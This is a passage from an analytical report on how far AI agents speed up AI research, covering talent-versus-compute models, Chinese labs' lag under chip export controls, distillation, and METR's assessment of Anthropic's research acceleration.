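AI researchers will save compute in this way only if they can tell which ideas are worth testing. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by showing models two research ideas and asking which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers and let it search older papers for related work. A model got no credit if it changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places. On 1,585 pairs that each included a more recent idea, the trained model chose the better one 77% of the time. Without the training it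 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and compared them with the system on 45 harder pairs. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. The difference is too small to show that the system is better, but the experts' score suggests that human experts are poor at this task too.

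Even imperfect judgement could save many experiments. Suppose a company has eight ideas and can afford to test only one. If it chooses at random, it has a 12.5% chance of testing the best. If it uses a knockout tournament, with a model that picks the better idea in each pair 77% of the time, the chance rises to 46%. The system was right only 64% of the time on unpublished ideas, which would lower the chance to 26%. The real figures would be lower still, because the last ideas remaining would probably be close in quality.

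*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a similar test using results from public leaderboards. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 chose correctly 61% of the time without special training, while a small model with 8 billion parameters reached 77% after special training. However, the main test was easier than real research because it left out pairs with very similar results and used ideas from the same years as the training examples.

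Choosing between two finished proposals is only a small part of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on much more of it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In what they call shadow evaluations, they gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

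The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and began with hypotheses much like the authors'. But they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

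Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget, so more money probably wouldn't have fixed the papers' problems. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach, but that preference wouldn't easily explain their complaints about unclear writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

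Newer models do seem to have better judgement about smaller decisions. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken the work in an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the answer from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, better 64% of the time. The improvement between the two models is more informative than either score, because Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the scores don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do.

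Progress in judgement is hard to measure partly because experts disagree about what good judgement is. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that other researchers would agree with its answers 77% of the time. Experts can also agree and be wrong. In the study by Wen and colleagues, individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, yet the majority did no better than chance. A model could therefore learn to match experts' preferences without getting better at predicting which experiments will work.

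### Faster researchers

One researcher who thinks 50 times as fast can achieve more than 50 ordinary researchers, because each step can build on the last and nobody duplicates work. If λ = 0.4, a heavy penalty for working in parallel, employing 50 times as many researchers helps only as much as making the existing ones think five times as fast.

However, faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. Suppose each round of a project takes four days of thought and three days of running code. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast finishes a round in just over three days instead of seven, so the project goes only 2.3 times as fast. The researcher could work on other projects during the wait, but only if there are spare chips to run those experiments.

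A thought experiment from 2025 compares three imaginary companies to estimate the combined effect of researchers' speed, number and quality. Each company can use the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | The usual mix | Level of the world's 100 best |
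| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a real company with 10 million chips for one year and 200,000 AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. SlowCorp represents the opposite, a company with fewer, less able staff who are 50 times slower.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to do badly. The thought experiment's creator guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match SlowCorp's total progress. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, so it should progress at least ten times as fast, and the creator's best guess is about 20 times. For this to be wrong, extra talent would have to stop helping at just the level that human researchers happen to have reached. Aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do could run the same thought experiment, and they would be wrong to conclude that thinking at our speed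 would hardly help them.

But in a CES function, losing talent can reduce progress far more than adding talent increases it. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at NormalCorp, NormalCorp makes almost 60 times as much progress as SlowCorp, while AutomatedCorp makes only five times as much as NormalCorp. These ratios don't include differences in quality.

Critics also questioned why SlowCorp seems so hopeless. It has 625,000 chips for each member of staff, a ratio that doesn't suit today's research methods, and it couldn't finish a normal large training run in a week. If companies had always worked under these conditions, they might have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the work of choosing settings. SlowCorp would then do much better, though nobody can say how much. Another critic imagined a SlowCorp that had 200,000 chips for 50 years and whose staff worked one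 four-hour session a year. It would have about as much time to think as the original but could finish long training runs, so it would probably achieve far more. The creator replies that we should ignore such hardware problems and imagine that SlowCorp's chips are also 50 times as fast. That rule is fair but hard to follow when the argument depends on intuition.

One critic also objected that a thousand AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Others doubted that AI systems would be good at questioning their own assumptions. The thought experiment assumes that AI systems match the best human researchers, but the shadow evaluations suggest that the agents tested did not yet do so.

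### Dividing chips between agents and experiments

Chips that run AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so even when talent is abundant, using it leaves less compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat inference compute and experimental compute as separate inputs, either of which could become a bottleneck.

Suppose a company has a fixed number of research chips, and AI agents supply all its talent. Write N for the compute that runs agents, K for experimental compute and a for the talent each unit of agent compute provides, so that L = a × N. The company should move chips from experiments to agents until one more chip would add the same amount of progress in either use. With the CES function, this happens when:

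N/K = ((1−γ)/γ)^σ × a^(σ−1)

When agents become more productive, each chip that runs them provides more talent, which is a reason to run more. But the company needs fewer chips for the same amount of talent, and can use the rest for experiments. The company should give agents a larger share of its chips if σ is above 1, and a smaller share if σ is below 1. The table shows what happens when agents become a hundred times as productive, starting from an even split and with γ = ½.

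| σ | Agents' best share of compute | Speed-up with the best split | Speed-up if the split stays even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 99% | 50 times | 30 times |

These figures are only an illustration, but they show that moving chips between uses can ease a bottleneck. With σ = 0.5, progress can be at most twice as fast if experimental compute stays fixed, but up to four times as fast if the company moves chips from agents to experiments as the agents improve.

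The formula assumes that a company can move its chips freely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run, for security reasons, and the number of chips used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models used about 85% of the freed capacity.

OpenAI reports that median use of agents in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If agents' share of research compute rose as steeply, someone using the formula in reverse, to infer σ from how companies divide their chips, might conclude that talent and compute are strong substitutes.

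But a rise from near zero mostly shows that researchers have started using agents. The formula leaves out human staff, who supplied almost all the talent until recently. Suppose instead that the staff provide one unit of talent, the company has one unit of compute, γ = ½ and σ = 0.5, so that talent and compute are strong complements. Agents aren't worth running until a passes 1. Their best share of compute then climbs from zero to 17% when a is about 6, and falls back to 8% when a reaches 100. So agents' share would rise steeply at first even if compute were about to become a severe bottleneck.

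The evidence will be more informative once agents are a normal part of research. If they keep improving and companies give them a growing share of research compute, that will point towards substitution, while a falling share will point towards complementarity. AI companies don't yet publish the figures needed to tell. OpenAI says that compute limits its progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

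### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI

Better AI can add to research by doing the same tasks with less compute, or by taking over tasks that only people could do before. Most formulas treat the two as equivalent. Tadepalli points out that these formulas imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, a takeoff requires both kinds of improvement. The October 2026 paper estimates whether each has been fast enough for a takeoff in that model.

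To estimate how quickly AI labour has become more efficient, Tadepalli relies mainly on the fall in the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. Combined with three estimates of training efficiency, this suggests that AI labour has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

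Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates how AI spreads to new tasks from METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks METR uses to measure it. By this estimate, each time the time horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of a takeoff. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the cost of AI labour is more likely than the range of tasks AI can do to prevent a takeoff.

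The shadow evaluations give some reason to doubt this. Tadepalli assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they get longer, but the agents completed days of engineering work and failed at deciding which ideas deserved a proper test. If judgement doesn't improve as fast as the time horizon grows, AI will take over the remaining tasks more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

The efficiency estimate may also be too high, because it compares progress only with the growth in staff. Including compute as a research input with a weight of ⅔, and using the growth rates Ho and Whitfill give for OpenAI, lowers the central estimate from 1.07 to 0.8. But published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by up to a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a takeoff occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs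 combined.

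## Organisations with many researchers and little compute

No company has yet had millions of AIs doing research, but some organisations already have skilled human researchers and few chips. The closest examples are Chinese AI developers, which can't freely buy the best American chips, and universities. If talent can easily replace compute, these organisations should be able to keep up with the leading American companies. Whitfill and Wu's estimates include DeepSeek but don't compare companies.

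Comparing Chinese and American developers covers only part of the range that matters. A Chinese developer may have ten times as many researchers per chip as a leading American one, but AI researchers could raise the ratio of talent to compute by a factor of hundreds.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Since then, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese chips can't yet make up the shortfall. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as its Chinese rival Huawei. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028.

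Company budgets differ by a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. When Nathan Lambert of Interconnects visited Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, he shocked its researchers by joking that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100 chips to use.

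The gap in research compute may be smaller than the gap in spending. Lambert points out that Chinese companies have had more chips left for training because they have had fewer customers to serve, and that they have obtained some compute by getting around the controls. But Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that Chinese companies use most of their compute to deliver current projects, while OpenAI has plenty for exploring new designs (quoted in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*).

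DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently thinks compute is the main obstacle. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) describes a leaked transcript, unconfirmed by DeepSeek, of a meeting with potential investors in May 2026. According to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, Liang says in the transcript that talent is not the bottleneck and that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-generation chips. A founder raising money has reason to blame a shortage that money might fix, but also has reason to play down any weakness.

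The shortage of chips can also lead a company to lose talent. Liang said it affected DeepSeek's ability to keep its best specialists, according to Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026). Pay probably matters too. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. If Chinese companies have less talent as well as less compute, their lag isn't due only to a shortage of chips.

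### What scarcity produced

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, or almost 2.8 million chip-hours. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only that final run, not the earlier research and experiments.

Some of DeepSeek's savings came from new methods. A language model stores information about the text it has read so far, and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses this information, which reduces the memory needed to run the model. Another method, GRPO, saves compute in reinforcement learning. The standard approach trains a second model to estimate how well the first is doing. GRPO instead has the first model answer each question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it needs no second model. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, its first major reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 ×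 10²⁴ operations to train, and its speculative estimate for OpenAI's earlier o1 is 4 × 10²⁵.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, activating 16 of the 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, in its layers. K3 also lets later layers draw directly on the outputs of groups of earlier ones. In Moonshot's experiments, this change alone let a model match the performance of a standard design while using 20% less training compute. Moonshot says all its improvements together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

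A 2.5-fold gain in a year is no faster than the industry's usual progress, which most estimates put at between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year. To make up for a shortage of compute, a company has to improve its algorithms faster than its rivals do. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish many of their methods, so companies with more chips can use them.

Epoch AI considers whether scarcity might make researchers more inventive. OpenAI and Google had plenty of compute when they developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This gives little support to the view that scarcity leads to bigger discoveries, though it doesn't prove that the ideas needed so many chips. A company with little compute does have more reason to try a risky idea that could save a lot of it, while a leader may stick to a proven recipe because a failed run would cost it far more.

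### How far behind they are

Most of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, so their lag behind the best closed models is a rough measure of how well Chinese developers are keeping up. The machine learning engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score on a fixed index of benchmarks. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

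The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

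Benchmarks may understate how far followers lag, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Benchmark comparisons also cover only released models, so they understate the lag if leading companies hold back stronger ones. Liang's own estimate is much longer, putting DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the US with a twentieth of the compute, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese news site's selection from the transcript.

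### How far behind a company should be on its own

To judge whether a lag of three to seven months is short, we need to know how far behind a company with a tenth of the compute would be if it learned nothing from the leader. The feedback model from earlier gives a rough answer. Assume that both companies have equal talent and have been improving steadily for years. The leader then has two advantages. It can use ten times as much compute for its final training runs, and its larger number of experiments has given it better algorithms. If E is the follower's research effort as a share of the leader's, the leader's algorithms are E^(−r) times as efficient, and:

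lag in years = ln(10 × E^(−r)) / ln(G)

G is the yearly growth in effective training compute. It is about 15- to 50-fold if training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows three- to tenfold. The table uses equal weights on talent and compute, and returns to research effort (r) of 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

| How talent and compute combine | Follower's research effort, compared with the leader's | Expected lag |
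|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 55% | 10–14 months |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 32% | 12–17 months |
| Complements (ρ = −0.4) | 24% | 13–19 months |
| Fixed proportions | 10% | 17–24 months |

The ranges overlap so much that even a perfect measurement of the lag would reveal little about ρ. A tenfold difference in compute is too small, and the pace of past progress too uncertain, to distinguish between the formulas.

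The observed lag is also shorter than any in the table. Even if researchers were perfect substitutes for chips, an isolated company would be at least ten months behind. Chinese companies probably either learn a great deal from the leaders or have a less severe shortage of compute than their budgets suggest. If the compute gap were threefold instead of tenfold, the Cobb-Douglas lag would fall to about six to eight months. Chinese companies might instead have much more talent than the leaders, but their lower pay and Liang's account of losing specialists make this unlikely.

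### What followers take from leaders

Following costs less than leading because followers don't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Once OpenAI released o1, other companies knew that reasoning models worked and roughly what they did, and several built their own within months. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs and talk to one another. Lambert thinks Chinese companies need less money largely because they focus on catching up instead of inventing the next approach.

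Copying can only partly help a company catch up. Epoch AI notes that a company which understood a rival's new method immediately would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moved further ahead. The large share that MiniMax and Z.ai spend on experiments suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the cost of research. Leaders also copy, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic method behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement.

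Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a leader's model many questions and training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to pass the reasoning skills of its own R1 model on to smaller models.

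R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. Of the smaller models distilled from it, one with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers chose, and learning to reason across many kinds of tasks usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning as well. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several times but doesn't close it. It concludes that talent and borrowing together probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute.

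Borrowing could still explain the short lag. If followers could copy all the leader's algorithms immediately, only the tenfold gap in training compute would remain, and the formula gives a lag of seven to ten months. If distillation then cut the compute they needed by three quarters, the lag would fall to three or four months, about what Raschka measured. This calculation doesn't include research effort, so the result would be the same whether talent replaced compute perfectly or not at all.

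Distillation probably doesn't fully explain Moonshot's success. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that it clearly contributed to K3 but came nowhere near explaining all of it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, agreed that distillation alone couldn't explain the model, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. His view is more persuasive because OpenAI competes with Moonshot.

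### Telling talent from borrowing

Any company can copy published ideas, so copying can't easily explain why Moonshot beat richer followers. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind at release, by Raschka's measure. In July 2026, Lambert ranked K3 above the best models then available from Google DeepMind and Meta. Moonshot's researchers probably deserve some of the credit. But Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its chips, and rankings depend on which company released a model last. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index.

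Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1 and matched it. A large training run takes about three months, so Moonshot probably didn't start from scratch after studying Fable 5.1. It could still have trained an existing model further on Claude's answers, which would be a form of post-training. Mowshowitz judged K3 to be closer to the leaders in post-training than in pre-training, which fits borrowing better than a general advantage in talent.

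If leading companies kept their strongest models private, followers that depend on distillation should fall behind more than those that rely on their own ideas. A sudden change in the supply of chips would better test whether Chinese companies can do without large amounts of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028. If Chinese companies then quickly caught up, with much the same researchers as before, compute must have been holding them back. If their lag hardly changed, either their researchers had already made up for most of the shortage or something else was limiting them.

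Companies could show what talent has achieved with few chips by publishing which of their discoveries came from their own small experiments and which came from rivals' ideas. According to the leaked transcript, Liang said that research on step-by-step reasoning needed ideas and very few chips. If he is right, talent can replace compute in some kinds of research, even if DeepSeek can't keep up in every area.

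### Universities

Universities have worked with little compute for much longer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in 2022 and published the results in 2023. More of them named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers than for lack of compute, but had revised projects about equally often for either reason.

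These answers are weak evidence about frontier research today. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, and the survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out. The respondents had also had time to adapt to the compute available to them. One wrote that they deliberately chose projects that a lack of compute or data wouldn't block, and that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" of that kind. A company that wants to build the most capable model can't get around a shortage by choosing other projects.

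Respondents who used more compute worried more about running short of it, and heavy users in universities worried most. Gelles and colleagues treat large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, as an exception where compute does limit progress. They asked which input mattered more, but not how much of one could replace the other. A small team with idle chips would name talent as its main constraint whichever of the competing formulas is correct.

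University results may be more informative. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train as AlphaFold 2, but it scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90%.

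Academic researchers have also contributed original ideas. Standard attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text, compares each token with all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. Gated Delta Networks, introduced in late 2024, avoid this by keeping a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text. Lambert credits universities with much of the progress on such designs, and by mid-2026 Moonshot was using a related one in Kimi K3. University researchers helped develop the idea without frontier-scale compute, but it took a company with far more chips to show that it worked in a model with trillions of parameters.

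## Measured effects of AI agents on research inside AI companies

Studying a company whose talent suddenly grows is a better test than comparing organisations. Such growth began in 2026, as AI agents took on much of the research work at the leading American companies.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but not how much it speeds up research. If Claude took over a task and finished it no sooner than a person would, its share of the work would rise but research would not go any faster.

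### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR for this work. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, agents' spending and algorithmic efficiency.

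METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

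METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress had doubled, for example, that would mean it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is also confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It kept growing, however, so the assessment doesn't show what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was,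 which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. One lucky discovery could cause such a jump. The newer, unreleased models make this explanation less likely, because their scores kept rising at the faster pace.

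METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

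Anthropic's private estimates were similar. In August the company published a document saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. But METR and Anthropic used much of the same data, so their agreement adds only a little support.

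### Twelve times the talent, twice the pace

Anthropic's staff report a far larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported a few months earlier.

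Suppose that talent really rose twelvefold, the pace of progress doubled, and nothing else changed. If progress is proportional to talent raised to some power p, then:

12^p = 2, so p = ln 2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.28

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.28 on talent and 0.72 on compute. The compute weight is close to the ⅔ that Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's budget. But CES functions with a ceiling fit the same two figures equally well. The table shows the pace of progress that each function predicts when compute is fixed.

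| Function | Talent 12 times | Talent 100 times | Talent 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, compute weight 0.72 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.9 | none |
| CES, ρ = −0.2, compute weight ⅔ | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| CES, ρ = −0.83, equal weights | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

With ρ = −1 and equal weights, multiplying talent by twelve would make progress 1.85 times as fast, which is also well within METR's range. Anthropic could therefore be near the limit of what extra talent can achieve, or far from it.

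The figure of 12 is also unreliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier METR trial, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their early-2025 tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial shows how badly people can judge their own speed.

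Employees may also mean different things by "productive". An engineer who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours has done that task 12 times as fast, but might never have made the chart without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside group survey staff, especially those who clearly understand the different meanings of uplift.

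### Estimating uplift from code

The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. If output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and other work, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

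The estimated increase in researchers' total output depends little on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more of the other work. Researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, and they would then spend 17% of their time on it. The time saved would still raise their total output 2.75-fold. If code and other work are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers would write eight times as much code if AI made coding 4.8 times as fast. They would then spend 83% of their time coding, and their total output would rise 2.9-fold.

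This works only because the increase is close to eightfold. Anthropic said in its October filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. For a 45-fold increase, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 12 with an elasticity of 2. The newer figure therefore suggests a larger uplift, but the size of that uplift is much less certain.

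Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate from that trial is 1.83, and correcting for it lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers might also write code that adds little to their research because AI makes it easy or fun.

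Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents provide an uplift of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Kwa converts uplift into the pace of research with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. If the staff's figure of 12 were right, research would be almost four times as fast as without AI, well above METR's estimate.

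### Why the formula remains unknown

The gains from AI also take time to appear. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. The newest one can have contributed very little to progress measured up to October, so the uplift from earlier in the year is the relevant one. In March, Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4, which would imply a power of 0.5 instead of 0.28.

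Another problem is that the index measures capabilities, which rise with training compute as well as with research. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume. If the contribution from compute stayed the same while total progress doubled, the contribution from research must have tripled:

½ (compute) + 3 × ½ (research) = 2

The table shows the power p under different assumptions.

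| Researcher uplift | p if research output doubled | p if research output tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (staff polls, October) | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 4 (staff survey, March) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate from code) | 0.76 | 1.20 |

A power of 1.20 would mean that progress rises faster than talent. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the uplift was larger or that something else also helped. The other values still range from compute being by far the more important input to talent being by far the more important. The ceiling is just as uncertain. With a twelvefold uplift and equal weights, the ceiling is 38 times the starting pace if research output tripled (ρ of about −0.19), but 2.3 times if it only doubled.

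All these calculations treat experimental compute as fixed, but Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing quickly. In ordinary years, some of that growth makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If experimental compute grew faster than usual in 2026, the extra growth caused part of the speed-up, and the powers in the table are too high. METR's finding on compute doesn't settle this because it concerns training runs.

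Despite these problems, the assessment is evidence against the most extreme form of complementarity, in which talent and compute are used in fixed proportions and extra talent achieves nothing when chips are short. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate of an elasticity of about zero is hard to reconcile with a doubled pace that METR attributes mostly to AI, unless Anthropic also found a way to run many more near-frontier experiments.

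### How strong the feedback loop would have to be

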